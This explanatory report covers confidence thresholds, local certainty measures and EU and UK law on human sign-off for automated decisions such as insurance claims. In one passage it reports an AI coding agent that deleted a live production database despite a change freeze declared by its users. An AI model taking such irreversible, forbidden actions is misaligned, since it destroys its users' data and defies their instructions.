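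The system can also give closer cases more weight by counting each one as 1 divided by its distance from the new case. The distances are 1.1, 1.4, 1.4, 1.4 and 1.9 for the A cases, 1.2, 1.5 and 1.6 for the B cases, and 1.2 for the C case. The weights add up to 3.58 for A, 2.13 for B and 0.83 for C, so A's share is 3.58 ÷ 6.54, or 54.7%. Weighting makes little difference here because most of the cases are about equally far away. The patent mentions thresholds of 25%, 50% and 90%. With a 50% threshold, the insurer would pay the claim in full without review, and with a 90% threshold, an operator would decide. If the action is an amount of money, the system can instead estimate the probability that the right amount lies within a set tolerance of the suggested amount.

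Nine neighbours are too few for the insurer's usual threshold. If just one disagrees in a simple vote, the share in agreement falls to 8 ÷ 9, or 89%, so thresholds of 0.90, 0.95 and 0.99 all require every neighbour to agree. The insurer would need at least 20 neighbours to meet a threshold of 0.95 with one disagreeing.

A more serious problem is that the votes show what people did in similar cases, which may have been wrong. If claims handlers have wrongly refused holiday-let claims for years, all nine neighbours will be refusals and the action probability will be 100%. To avoid this, the insurer has to correct its stored cases when a decision turns out to be wrong.

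### Distances and ranges

The distance to the nearest case with a different action, 1.2 in the nine-case example, shows how close the claim is to getting a different answer. The Diveplane patent also describes an archetype, which can be the case that has the suggested action and lies farthest from every case with another action. The action runs if the new case is close enough to the archetype. To avoid relying on one chance match, another check sets aside the closest cases and allows the action only if the next closest are still near. The patent's legal claims include these three distance rules, while the other measures appear only in its description.

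A claim can pass the different-action check simply because it is far from every other claim. A houseboat claim might lie 50 from the nearest refusal, which looks far enough, but also 48 from the nearest payment.

The range check should catch the houseboat. It compares each feature of the new claim with the same feature among its neighbours. If the 30 most similar claims concern houses built between 1920 and 2010 and this house dates from 1740, the system flags the date for the operator. The system can require every feature to be in range, or it can allow a few exceptions or values slightly outside the range.

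It is sensible to allow a few features to be out of range, because this can happen by chance. If a claim and its 30 neighbours were random draws from the same population, each numerical feature would have a 2 in 31 chance of falling outside the neighbours' range. With 20 unrelated features, about three claims in four would have at least one feature out of range. The check also misses unusual combinations of features. For example, a large old house passes if its neighbours include small old houses and large new ones.

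### Residuals and complexity

A residual is the typical gap between a prediction and the true value. To find the feature residuals, the system hides one feature of a neighbouring case, predicts it from the other data, and averages the errors over the neighbourhood. It does this for every feature, including the inputs. If the system can predict the repair cost of similar claims to within £100 on average, the region is orderly. An average error of £400 suggests that the payment it recommends could also be far from the right amount.

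The Diveplane patent lists high entropy, high variance, low accuracy and weak correlations as possible signs of regional model complexity, but gives no single formula for it. Entropy measures how mixed the neighbours' actions are. It is 0 when all the actions are the same, 1.35 bits for the split of five, three and one, and 1.58 bits when three actions are equally common.

These signs can conflict. An insurer might have ten past leak claims with payments from £500 to £9,500, each exactly £50 per square metre of damaged floor. The variance is high, but anyone with the floor area can work out the payment, so a rule based on variance would send these claims to operators unnecessarily. Accuracy on similar past claims is closest to what the insurer wants to know. The other signs are mainly useful when the insurer knows too few outcomes to measure accuracy.

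To measure the fractal dimension, the system draws a box around the neighbouring cases, divides it into smaller boxes and counts how many of those contain cases. Each time the width of the boxes halves, cases along a line (dimension 1) need twice as many boxes, and cases spread over a surface (dimension 2) need four times as many. In the patent, the system compares the box count, rather than the dimension, with a threshold and lets the action run if the count is low. But 30 neighbours can occupy at most 30 boxes, while cases that varied freely in ten features would need 1,024 boxes after a single halving, so the count is probably of little use for claims with dozens of features. A low dimension also doesn't make the right action predictable, because cases can lie along a line and still have random outcomes.

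The patent also includes a check on the reasons for a decision. If an applicant's height contributed more than a set amount to a loan decision, or the credit score contributed too little, the decision goes to a person. This could stop a high-confidence decision that the lender would not want to defend.

A firm can combine these measures, but each extra check adds reviews. If the insurer used seven independent checks and each passed 95% of claims, only 70% would pass all seven. Operators would have to review 3,000 claims a month, as many as under the 0.95 confidence threshold.

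### Conviction

Conviction is the expected surprise divided by the surprise observed for a case. In information theory, the surprise of an event with probability P is −ln P, so an event with a probability of one half has a surprise of 0.7, and one with a probability of 1 in 1,000 has a surprise of 6.9. An average case has a conviction of 1, and a case twice as surprising as average has a conviction of 0.5.

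There are several kinds of conviction, because there are several things to be surprised by. Hazard, Fusting and colleagues (2019), in *Natively Interpretable Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence*, derive the kind called prediction conviction as follows:

- The distance contribution, d, is the harmonic mean of the distances from the case to its nearest neighbours. For distances of 1.5, 2 and 3, it is 3 ÷ (1/1.5 + 1/2 + 1/3) = 2.
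- The residual size, r, combines the residuals of all the features at that point into one number.
- The researchers assume an exponential distribution with mean r, because it adds the fewest assumptions when only the mean is known. The probability of a distance of at least d is then e^(−d/r).
- The surprise is −ln(e^(−d/r)), which is simply d ÷ r.
- Prediction conviction is the average surprise over all the stored cases, divided by the surprise of this one.

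Dividing by the residual makes sense for spotting oddities, because a £200 gap between a claim and its neighbours is more unusual where the system usually predicts costs to within £100 than where it is usually £400 out. But the division has an awkward result when conviction decides which actions run. In the table below, repair cost is the only feature and the average surprise is 1.

| Claim | Distance contribution | Residual | Surprise | Conviction | If conviction must be at least 1 | If the residual must also be at most £200 |
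|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leak | £200 | £100 | 2 | 0.5 | Refer | Refer |
| Subsidence | £200 | £400 | 0.5 | 2 | Act | Refer |
| Broken window | £50 | £100 | 0.5 | 2 | Act | Act |

The leak and the subsidence claim are equally far from their neighbours, but prediction errors around the subsidence claim are four times as large. This extra noise makes its conviction four times as high, so the claim looks ordinary even though its prediction is less certain. A rule based on conviction alone would refer the leak for review and let the subsidence claim be paid without one.

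A limit on the residual fixes this. If the insurer also requires a residual of no more than £200, the subsidence claim goes to an operator and the broken window claim still goes through without one. The leak claim still goes to an operator, which is reasonable because it lies twice as far from similar claims as the usual error there. The insurer can base the limit on the largest payment error it can accept.

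### Checking the definitions

The Diveplane patent uses the same formula for prediction conviction, so the problem applies there too, even though the patent presents this kind of conviction as a proxy for accuracy. The patent allows a residual check alongside conviction but doesn't require one. It also describes detecting noisy features by comparing a feature's conviction among the neighbours with its conviction in the whole dataset.

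The patent's wider definition of certainty permits many measures of information, so two firms could both follow it and get different scores for the same claim. In one version, the system removes the stored case behind its suggestion and calculates how surprising it would be to add that case back. This score describes the stored case, so a new claim that matched the case poorly would get the same score as one that matched it well. This version therefore needs a separate distance check.

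*Surprisal Driven k-NN for Robust and Interpretable Nonparametric Learning* (Banerjee, Hazard and colleagues, 2023) defines a similarity conviction, which compares a case only with its neighbourhood. It is the average distance contribution of the neighbours divided by that of the case itself. If the subsidence claim's neighbours also have distance contributions of £200, its similarity conviction is 1. The leak also gets 1 if its neighbours' distance contributions equal its own. This version no longer favours noisy regions, but it doesn't penalise them either. The fence from the first section could have hundreds of close matches and a similarity conviction near 1, even though any decision about it would be a coin flip. A vote among its neighbours would reveal that uncertainty.

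Their residual conviction divides the average prediction error among the neighbours by the error on the case itself. If the error on the case is £200, residual conviction is 0.5 when the neighbours' errors average £100 and 2 when they average £400. Noise raises this measure too. The insurer can't compute the error on a suggested payment without already knowing the right payment. It can use residual conviction on facts it already knows, for example to check whether the stated floor area fits the rest of the form.

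The 2025 paper by Hazard and colleagues still divides a difference by its local uncertainty. In their example, a centimetre can matter when measuring a sapling but not when measuring a redwood. Residual conviction is again the expected error divided by the observed error, now adjusted for uncertainty in the values themselves. Because it is still a ratio, it needs a separate limit on the residual. The paper also prints the same formula for similarity conviction and surprisal contribution conviction, although the two perform differently in its tests. A firm that wanted to use either would have to check Howso's published code to see how they differ.

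### Thresholds without a test

The Diveplane patent does not report testing its thresholds for any measure. The percentages it mentions are examples, and it gives no error rates for the actions that would run or the cases that would go to operators.

The later papers do test conviction, but for finding anomalies. Banerjee and colleagues flagged every case with a conviction below 0.7 in 20 datasets with known outliers. They scored each method by F1, which combines the share of flagged cases that are outliers with the share of outliers that were flagged. Similarity conviction averaged 0.49, against 0.45 for the best competing method, a neural network. They recommend tuning the threshold for each dataset but admit that it is hard to set in advance, because it depends on the number of anomalies.

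Two years later, Hazard and colleagues found that 0.5 worked best on their benchmarks. On 41 datasets with several types of anomaly, similarity conviction alone ranked an anomaly above a normal case 77% of the time, compared with 88% for a much simpler nearest-neighbour method and 90% for a combination of Howso's measures.

Neither threshold can carry over to sign-off untested, because an anomaly is not the same as a wrong decision. The model may handle an unusual claim correctly and still get hundreds of ordinary fence claims wrong. Before using conviction, the insurer would have to replay past claims and compare error rates above and below each possible threshold. A later section covers tests that compare how well scores find wrong decisions.

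### Neighbourhood checks for other models

Most firms use models that don't consist of stored cases, but they can still keep a set of past cases alongside the model and use it to check each prediction.

The trust score divides the distance to the nearest case of any other class by the distance to the nearest case of the predicted class, usually after removing the most isolated cases in each class. In the nine-case example it is 1.2 ÷ 1.1, or 1.09, so the two classes are almost equally close. For the houseboat it is 50 ÷ 48, or 1.04, so using the trust score would send the claim to a person, even though it looked comfortably far from a refusal. But a ratio doesn't show whether both distances are large. If the houseboat lay 100 from the nearest refusal and 40 from the nearest payment, its trust score would be 2.5, although the insurer still had no similar claims.

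Tests of pointwise reliability, meaning how far a user can rely on a single prediction, set two conditions. The density test requires enough known cases near the new one, and the local-fit test requires the model to have been accurate on those cases. A houseboat claim would fail the density test because the insurer has few similar claims. A holiday let claim can pass the density test because there are plenty of similar claims, but fail the local-fit test because the model got many of them wrong. The insurer should run the local-fit test on claims that were not in the training data, since a large model may reproduce its training answers almost perfectly and look accurate everywhere.

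Local intrinsic dimensionality is related to the fractal dimension but uses only distances. It estimates how fast the number of neighbours grows with the search radius. If 10 cases lie within a distance of 1 and 40 within a distance of 2, doubling the radius multiplies the count by 4, or 2², so the dimension is 2. If 320 lie within a distance of 2, the count grows by a factor of 32, or 2⁵, so the dimension is 5. A high value means that the nearby cases differ from the new one in many ways at once, which makes them a poorer guide to it. Like the fractal dimension, it can't detect randomness in the outcomes.

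For photographs and text, comparing raw pixels or words often finds the wrong neighbours. Banerjee and colleagues describe an earlier method that compares a neural network's prediction with the nearest training cases in the network's own internal representations. This finds more meaningful neighbours, but it can miss differences that the network misses. If the network doesn't distinguish holiday lets from ordinary homes, it will represent them similarly, and the method may compare a new claim on a holiday let with claims on ordinary homes that the network decided correctly.

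### Fitting a simple model nearby

Another way to judge local complexity is to test whether a simple model can approximate the complex one near the case. *Understanding surrogate explanations* (Poyiadzi, Renard and colleagues, 2021) describes the usual way to build such a model, called a local surrogate. The method generates many artificial cases around the real one, records the complex model's output for each, and fits a simple model, such as a short decision tree, to those outputs. The surrogate's fidelity is how closely its outputs match the complex model's. If even a flexible surrogate has low fidelity, the complex model's outputs change in a complicated way near the case, which could be a reason to refer the case to a person.

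Fidelity also depends on how the surrogate is fitted. *Defining Locality for Surrogates in Post-hoc Interpretability* (Laugel, Renard and colleagues, 2018) examines LIME, a widely used program that draws artificial cases from across the whole dataset and gives more weight to those near the case being explained. On data with two curved, interlocking groups, LIME's surrogates for three very different points all had boundaries with similar slopes, which followed the overall pattern of the data instead of its local shape. The paper proposes a method that finds the closest point at which the complex model changes its answer, then draws artificial cases around that point.

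On a credit dataset, average fidelity close to the case was 0.67 for LIME, 0.70 for LIME with a narrower weighting and 0.85 for the new method. With a cut-off of 0.80, an application with average fidelity would go to an operator under either version of LIME but go ahead without review under the new method, even though the credit model and the application were the same. A firm that used fidelity to decide which cases need review could therefore pay for reviews because its surrogate model was poor.

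A more fundamental problem is that high fidelity isn't evidence that a decision is right, because a surrogate imitates the model and has no information about the truth. The X-ray classifier described earlier labelled nearly every image in one group as diseased, so a rule that always answered "diseased" would imitate it almost perfectly within that group. A firm would still need to check outcomes on similar cases.

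### How many neighbours, and how far away

Every measure in this section depends on which cases count as neighbours. One mistaken record can swing the result if there are too few, while too many will include cases of a different kind. Suppose the model got six of the insurer's nine scooter-battery fires wrong. With nine neighbours, the local error rate for a new scooter fire is 67%. With 30, the neighbours also include 21 other electrical fires, and if the model got one of those wrong, the rate drops to 7 ÷ 30, or 23%. An operator should see the claim either way, but a problem that affected fewer of the scooter claims could go unnoticed with 30 neighbours.

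The Diveplane patent allows neighbours to be chosen as a fixed number of cases, a fixed percentage of the data, everything within a set distance, or everything up to the point where the cases thin out. A set distance has an advantage for sign-off because when the search finds almost nothing, as with the houseboat, the lack of neighbours is itself a reason to refer the claim. A fixed number always returns a full set of neighbours, however unlike the new claim they are. In their 2025 paper, Hazard and colleagues let the number vary from case to case, and by default they stop adding neighbours when the next one would contribute less than about 5%.

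The size of the neighbourhood can even reverse an explanation. Poyiadzi and colleagues fitted surrogates around one point at a range of radii. The surrogates indicated that a higher value of one feature made a particular answer more likely at the widest radius but less likely at narrower radii. An operator could read that the age of a house counted for or against a claim, depending on a setting chosen by someone else. The researchers recommend examining a range of radii instead of seeking a single right one. They also fitted 500 surrogates on different random samples at each radius to see how much the results varied.

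Similarity becomes harder to measure as the number of features grows. If 10,000 claims are spread evenly over the possible values of every feature, a box just large enough to hold the 100 claims nearest a new one has to span 10% of each feature's range with two features, 63% with ten, and 91% with 50. With 50 features, the "nearest" claims therefore come from almost the whole range of every feature. Real claims are less spread out than this, because features such as floor area and repair cost tend to rise together, but adding irrelevant features makes the problem worse.

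Hazard and colleagues (2019) measure the distance between two cases by multiplying the differences on all the features and taking a root, instead of adding the differences up. Changing repair costs from pounds to pence then multiplies every distance by the same factor, which doesn't change the order of the neighbours. In an ordinary sum, the same change would make cost outweigh every other feature. The drawback of multiplying is that a single exact match makes the product zero, so two houses with three bedrooms each would count as identical even if one was a cottage with a broken window and the other a villa with fire damage. The researchers avoid this by using the expected difference between two uncertain values. Two measurements of 100, each with a standard deviation of 10, differ by about 11.3 on average, so the distance never reaches zero.

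Banerjee and colleagues also divide each feature's difference by its residual. This puts pounds, years and square metres on a common scale and reduces the influence of features that the system can't predict. A random claim reference number, for instance, would count for little. Distances and residuals depend on each other, so the system starts with a rough guess and repeats the calculation. The residuals usually settle after three or four rounds.

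No choice of distance or size will suit every claim, but the insurer can check whether the choice matters for a given claim. It could compute the local error rate with 10, 30 and 100 neighbours and act without review only if all three rates were acceptable. For a burst pipe, with thousands of similar claims on file, the three rates should be similar. For the scooter fire they would differ, and the claim would go to an operator because the error rate among its 10 nearest neighbours would be too high.

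## Requiring a person by consequence or by law

Every score, local or not, estimates how likely a suggestion is to be wrong. Some organisations and legislators require human sign-off for certain actions regardless of the score, partly because some mistakes are permanent and partly because people may be owed a human decision about their own affairs.

### Mistakes that nobody can undo

In *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, Ghanem (2026) describes an AI coding agent that deleted a live production database in 2025, although its users had declared a freeze on changes. A stored snapshot saved the data. The vendor then separated test data from live data, improved its ability to undo changes and added a mode in which the agent can plan but not act. Ghanem concludes that what mattered was whether anyone could reverse the action, not what the agent had been told.

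A confidence threshold offers little protection here, because a model can assign high confidence to a disastrous command. If an agent runs 5,000 server commands a day, each with a well-calibrated confidence of 99.9%, about five a day will still be wrong. An engineer can fix a mistaken program restart in minutes, but nobody can recover customer records if the agent deletes the only copy.

Requiring sign-off for such commands takes little reviewer time when they are rare. If 20 of the 5,000 daily commands delete data that has no backup, reviewers need to check only those 20. The firm could also keep deleted files for 30 days, so that most wrong deletions could be undone and much less sign-off would be needed.

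### A right to a human decision

The moral argument would hold even if the model made fewer mistakes than people. In 2020 the UK exams regulator adjusted students' grades with an algorithm based on their schools' past results, and about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. The case appears in *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025), a paper on human oversight from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS). Even if the algorithm had been more accurate on average, a student could have objected that nobody had judged her own work. Someone refused a loan or an insurance payment may likewise want to put their case to a person who can change the decision and answer for it.

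But if operators wrongly refuse 5% of valid claims and the model wrongly refuses 2%, giving every claimant a human decision means more wrong refusals. Most claimants would also rather receive £1,800 today than wait for someone to approve it. A right to have a person reconsider a refusal avoids many of these errors and delays, though it helps only those who ask.

### Five properties that cap automation

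Ghanem's scheme covers software security, where AI models now write code, defend systems and probe them for weaknesses. It rates each type of action on five properties:

- **Consequence:** how much harm a wrong action would do.
- **Reversibility:** whether, and how quickly, someone can undo it.
- **Time-criticality:** how the time available compares with the time a competent reviewer needs.
- **Verifiability:** whether there is a reliable check that is independent of the model.
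- **Adversarial exposure:** whether an attacker could shape the inputs, or the action touches the AI's own training data, detection thresholds or checks.

The ratings set the most automation that an action may have:

| Most automation allowed | Conditions | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Runs alone | Low consequence, fast automatic undo, strong independent check, low exposure | Merging duplicate security alerts |
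| Runs within preset limits, with audits and a live veto | Too urgent for review and either reversible or verifiable; or one condition short of running alone | Blocking a suspicious source, with the block expiring automatically |
| Needs sign-off each time | High consequence or hard to undo, with time for an informed review | Merging code that controls who can log in |
| Advice only | Weak independent check, and either high consequence or high exposure | Interpreting odd behaviour in a control system that an attacker may have influenced |

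A person must always make some decisions, such as whether to change the preset limits, retrain a model or switch off a safeguard, so an agent cannot expand its own powers.

The five properties do not include the model's confidence. The closest is verifiability, which requires evidence from outside the model, and Ghanem proposes a way to measure how independent that evidence is. Suppose an AI writes flawed code in 10% of changes, and a checker misses 20% of flaws that someone else planted. If their failures were unrelated, flawed code would get past the checker in 2% of changes. If it gets past in 6%, the ratio of the actual rate to the expected rate is 3, which means the checker misses the AI's flaws three times as often as planted ones. A second model from the same family could agree with the first and add very little assurance.

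The scheme is severe when applied to the insurer. Claimants write the forms and take the photographs, so exposure is high, and most claims have no independent check. The system could therefore only advise, and operators would decide all 10,000 claims. That would cost £200,000 a month even if operators made no mistakes, compared with £92,000 for reviews and errors combined at a threshold of 0.95. To automate small claims within preset limits, the insurer would need an independent check, such as matching invoices against the repairer's own records, and a reliable way to recover mistaken payments. Ghanem did not design the scheme for insurance and leaves each organisation to define "high" and "low", but the example shows that a few cautious ratings can rule out a lot of automation.

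Read literally, the conditions would also let an irreversible, high-consequence action run without sign-off if it was urgent and verifiable. Elsewhere, Ghanem limits this kind of automation to reversible actions with bounded consequences, and says the machine should not be able to take any action outside those limits that cannot wait for approval. A firm adopting the scheme should write both restrictions into the rule itself. The scheme is also untested, since Ghanem reports no experiment.

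### Confidence tiers with a list of exceptions

Many designs combine a score with a list. Cherifi (2026), in *Autonomous Edge-Deployed AI Agents for Electric Vehicle Charging Infrastructure Management*, describes an agent that diagnoses faults at charging stations and chooses a repair, such as resetting a lost connection. Its confidence score combines ten signals. Two are local measures: how often the repair fixed similar incidents in the past, and how far the incident lies from the nearest training example. The score then places the repair in one of five tiers:

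| Confidence | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0.90 or above | The agent acts and records what it did |
| 0.85 to 0.90 | The agent acts and notifies an operator |
| 0.70 to 0.85 | The agent recommends a repair and waits up to four hours for sign-off |
| 0.50 to 0.70 | An operator takes over, with the full context |
| Below 0.50 | A human expert handles the incident |

People must handle some actions regardless of the score, including operating high-voltage switches, grid protection relays and emergency stops, and changing firmware that affects safety. A middle group of actions, which includes ending a customer's charging session or changing the power level, needs a person's confirmation even when confidence is high.

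Cherifi gives a formula for a single threshold, the lowest score at which failures among automatic actions stay within a target rate. But the paper gives no target rate and does not derive the four cut-offs from the formula. In a test on 18,000 labelled incidents, the system resolved 78% without a person, with a false-positive rate of 3.8%. The paper does not report results by tier, so the test cannot show whether 0.90 is a better cut-off than 0.80, or whether repairs in the "notify" tier fail more often than those above it.

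If the 3.8% is the share of automatic repairs that were wrong, a network with 500 incidents a day would have about 15 wrong repairs daily. Cherifi both built the system and tested it, on a curated set of incidents instead of a live network.

Unlike the score, the list of exceptions can account for how badly someone could be hurt when a repair fails. One of the score's ten signals is whether a repair touches safety-critical parts, but Cherifi fitted the weights to records of whether past repairs had worked, so that signal's weight can reflect only how often such repairs fail.

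A list also needs enforcement outside the model. One of Cherifi's training examples puts a firmware patch in the middle group, which needs confirmation, but marks it as requiring no escalation. A model trained on many such examples could learn to ignore the rule. The published safety check uses ordinary code to reject the most dangerous actions, but it has no dedicated step that asks for confirmation of actions in the middle group.

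*Neuro-Symbolic Agents for Regulated Process Automation* (Rombach, Lauer and Mehdiyev, 2026) proposes a similar combination for drug manufacturing. When something goes wrong in production, an AI could draft the first summary alone, but a person would have to approve a severity rating that triggers a mandatory report to the authorities. Even steps that are normally automatic would go to a person when uncertainty is high. The consequences of a step thus set the minimum level of oversight, and uncertainty can add to it. This seems sensible, although it too is untested.

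### What GDPR Article 22 requires

Some such rules are already law. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied in the EU since 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to "a decision based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or "similarly significantly affects" them. In its 2023 ruling on the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice treated this right as a prohibition, so it protects people even if they never object.

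An organisation may still automate such a decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the organisation must at least let the person obtain human intervention after the decision, give their point of view and contest the outcome. Article 22 therefore does not require human sign-off on every significant decision, and neither the exceptions nor these rights depend on the model's confidence.

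Article 22 could still change. In late 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting it as part of a wider revision of digital law. EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, found in *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) that EU governments' first compromise text appeared to have dropped the change. The governments settled their negotiating position on the whole package in October, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). The European Parliament will probably not adopt its position until February 2027, according to KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026), so the original Article 22 remains in force in December 2026.

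### Whether the confident cases are "solely automated"

At a threshold of 0.95, the insurer decides 7,000 of its 10,000 monthly claims without an operator. Article 22 refers to "a decision", which suggests looking at each claim separately, and nobody considered the individual circumstances of those 7,000. The insurer might still argue that its process as a whole involves people, because operators review the other 3,000 claims and a manager chose the threshold. Reuben Binns and Michael Veale, who examined this problem in 2021, call it selective automation, where a process has adequate human input in general but none for some of the people it affects.

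The 2018 guidelines from EU data protection authorities support the same conclusion. Under them, human involvement must be more than a token gesture, and must come from someone who considers all the relevant data and has the authority and competence to change the decision. Choosing a threshold months earlier does not meet that description. The insurer therefore probably needs one of the three exceptions for any automatically decided claim that significantly affects the claimant.

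Referring the 3,000 claims to a person may not satisfy the law either. Uber said that its staff had reviewed its decisions to close drivers' accounts on suspicion of fraud, but in 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found that Uber had not shown this review to be much more than symbolic. In the SCHUFA case, the Court of Justice held that calculating a credit score can itself be the automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on the score when deciding whether to offer a contract. Neither case involved a confidence threshold, but an insurer whose operators approve nearly every suggestion would have the same difficulty showing that people make the decisions.

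The EDPS also rejects the assumption that a decision is human whenever a person supervises it. It cites a tool that police in Durham, England, introduced in 2017 to rate suspects' risk of reoffending. Officers had the final say on custody or rehabilitation but frequently followed the tool. Where operators rely heavily on a system's recommendations, the EDPS urges a "presumption of automation by default", so that the organisation applies the safeguards it would need if the system acted alone. This is practical advice, not a legal interpretation.

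The paper also warns against assuming that a system will detect its own limits and hand over unusual cases. For welfare claims, it suggests alerting an operator when, for example, income records conflict with what the applicant declared. A check like this can catch a case the model has scored with high confidence.

The insurer could reduce its legal risk by automating only full payments and sending every refusal to an operator. If 700 of the 7,000 automated claims were refusals, reviewing them would cost another £14,000 a month. That might be worth spending even without the legal benefit if a wrong refusal costs far more than a wrong payment. The insurer could instead rely on the contract exception and review refusals on request, but under the guidelines' narrow interpretation of "necessary", it would have to show why a less intrusive process would not work.

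### What Article 14 of the AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act focuses on the system rather than the individual decision. Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, stay alert to automation bias (the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily), override or reverse an output, and stop the system. Oversight must be "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use".

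None of this generally requires sign-off on each action. A lender could let high-confidence credit decisions take effect immediately and still comply, as long as trained staff monitored them and could intervene. Ben Green has criticised laws of this kind, questioning whether people can do that job well.

The Act is much stricter about identifying people at a distance, for example by matching faces from a street camera. Before anyone acts on a match, at least two competent people must verify it separately, even if the system's confidence is 99.99%. The law allows some exemptions for policing and border control.

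These duties do not apply yet. The National Law Review reports that an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed them for systems used in areas such as credit assessment, employment and critical infrastructure. They will apply to stand-alone systems from 2 December 2027 and to systems built into regulated products from 2 August 2028, according to Leaseurope's *New application dates high risk AI system rules*. A European lender using a confidence threshold in December 2026 therefore has to comply with Article 22 but not yet with Article 14. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes pricing life and health insurance but not deciding home insurance claims, so the insurer may never have to comply with Article 14.

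### The British alternative

The United Kingdom kept Article 22 when it left the EU, then replaced it through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. The new rules took effect in February 2026 and generally allow organisations to automate significant decisions without meeting one of three exceptions. Tighter limits remain for decisions based on sensitive data, such as health records.

Under British law, an organisation that automates a significant decision must tell the person about it and let them comment, obtain human intervention and contest the result. A British insurer could automate refusals of burst-pipe claims by default, whereas an EU insurer would first have to find an exception. British law counts a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". Because that wording still focuses on the individual decision, having operators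 review the doubtful claims would not exempt the insurer from providing safeguards for those the system decides confidently.

### Whether the cost of an error already covers the stakes

Supporters of cost-based thresholds can reply that separate lists are unnecessary, because the error cost in their formula already covers the stakes. That cost does not have to be exact. If a model is right 99.9% of the time, a £20 review by an error-free operator pays for itself when an error would cost more than £20,000. A firm may not know whether losing a database would cost £2 million or £20 million, but either figure justifies the review.

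High stakes can also be a reason not to wait for a person. *A Generative AI-Driven Reliability Layer for Action-Oriented Disaster Resilience* (Lim, 2026) describes a disaster-warning system that sets its thresholds by penalising missed warnings more heavily than false alarms. If missing a flood were 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the system should warn people once the probability of a flood passed 1%. A rule that sent every high-consequence action to an operator could delay the warning until the flood arrived. The system does refer low-confidence recommendations to a municipal operator, which is reasonable only if the operator can respond in time.

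The cost formula gives a strange answer when the possible loss has no limit. With an error-free operator, the threshold rises towards 1 as the cost of an error grows, so every case goes to a person. But if operators are wrong 5% of the time, the threshold never rises above 0.95, even for a mistake that would destroy the firm. The formula assumes that wrongly approving an action costs the same as wrongly stopping one.

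That assumption doesn't suit deletions, because wrongly keeping a file wastes some storage, while wrongly deleting it may be a disaster. Suppose one proposed deletion in 1,000 is wrong, and operators catch 95% of the wrong ones. Sign-off then cuts the rate of wrong deletions to one in 20,000. If wrongly stopped deletions cost almost nothing, a £20 review is worthwhile once a wrong deletion would cost more than about £21,000. With the costs separated in this way, the formula selects much the same actions for sign-off as the consequence-based view. Sign-off helps less, though, if operators tend to miss the same mistakes as the model.

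It is harder to know the model's error rate precisely enough. If an error would cost £10 million and an error-free operator could review the decision for £20, the formula would allow automation only if the model was wrong in fewer than two cases per million. To be reasonably sure of that, the insurer would need about 1.5 million comparable decisions without a mistake, or more than 12 years of claims. A confidence of 99.9999% reported by the model can't replace that evidence. A fixed list is a practical response to this lack of evidence. If the loss really has no limit, even a one in 20,000 chance of it is too high, so the firm should make the action reversible or not take it.

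Costs also represent the right to a human decision poorly, because a person can object to an automated decision even when it is correct. The formula could include a charge for every automated decision, right or wrong. If that charge was £25 and an error-free review cost £20, the insurer would refer every claim, including those the model was certain to get right. But the insurer could not work out from claims data whether the charge should be £25 or 25p. Legislators have to make that judgement, and the EU and the UK have made it differently.

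## Doubts about sign-off as a safeguard

Cost formulas and lists of exceptions both send cases to an operator, which is worthwhile only if the operator stops a fair share of the wrong decisions. Critics of case-by-case sign-off doubt that this happens. Some of them want public bodies to examine the whole system before anyone uses it. Some software companies have started to replace the human approver with a second model.

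### Abilities that oversight rules assume

*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2022) surveys 41 laws, guidelines and official documents. Twenty restrict "solely" automated decisions, as Article 22 of the GDPR does. Fourteen require officials to keep their discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human input.

All of them assume that a person can tell when an algorithm is wrong, but Green argues that most of the evidence suggests people can't. People defer to automated advice even after training, and when they override it, they often make the decision worse. Police in London judged matches from a live facial recognition system to be correct three times as often as they actually were. Judges in several parts of the United States, by contrast, frequently overrode recommendations to release defendants before trial, and were often harsher on Black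 defendants than on white defendants with the same risk score.

Human sign-off may fail partly because the task itself is hard. An agency usually adopts an algorithm because it predicts better than the staff do, then asks the same staff to check its predictions. Green points out that judging someone else's prediction can be harder than making one.

His second argument is that a human reviewer makes a bad system look acceptable. In 2016 Wisconsin's Supreme Court allowed judges to consult COMPAS, a score for the risk of reoffending, as long as they used their own discretion. It upheld the sentence in the case because the lower court would have imposed the same one without the score. But if the score may never change a sentence, there is no reason to use it, and if it may, the court's worries about errors and bias still apply. In Detroit, police arrested a Black man because of a false facial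 recognition match. The police chief blamed the investigators, although he had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green holds the chief and the system's suppliers more responsible because they chose to deploy it.

Much of this evidence concerns officials who review every case and have little they can check, such as a judge looking at a prediction of future crime. An insurer's operator can check a claim, for example by telephoning the bicycle shop. A threshold also sends operators the claims on which the model is weakest, so they can help without beating its average accuracy. Green himself cites child-welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, who overrode many of their algorithm's errors. His critique applies most strongly to organisations that have never measured which errors their operators catch, and he found no policy in his survey that required them to do this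 before putting a system into use.

### Reviewing the system before anyone uses it

Green would neither abolish human review nor ban algorithms. He proposes that an agency should first publish a report justifying the algorithm. Some uses would be off limits however accurate the system was, and he gives police facial recognition as an example. For the rest, the report would consider how much discretion the decision needs and how far tests support the algorithm:

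| | Decision needs little discretion | Decision needs a lot of discretion |
|---|---|---|
| **Less trustworthy algorithm** | Mainly people, with the algorithm only where research shows a benefit | People only |
| **More trustworthy algorithm** | Mainly or only the algorithm | Mainly people, with the algorithm only where research shows a benefit |

If the plan relies on human oversight, the agency would have to show that people can provide it. Green suggests experiments with members of the public, then with practitioners, followed by monitoring once the system is in use. In the proposal's second stage, the public or an elected body would have to approve the agency's report. Cambridge, Massachusetts, already has a similar procedure for surveillance technology, which city departments can't use without the council's approval.

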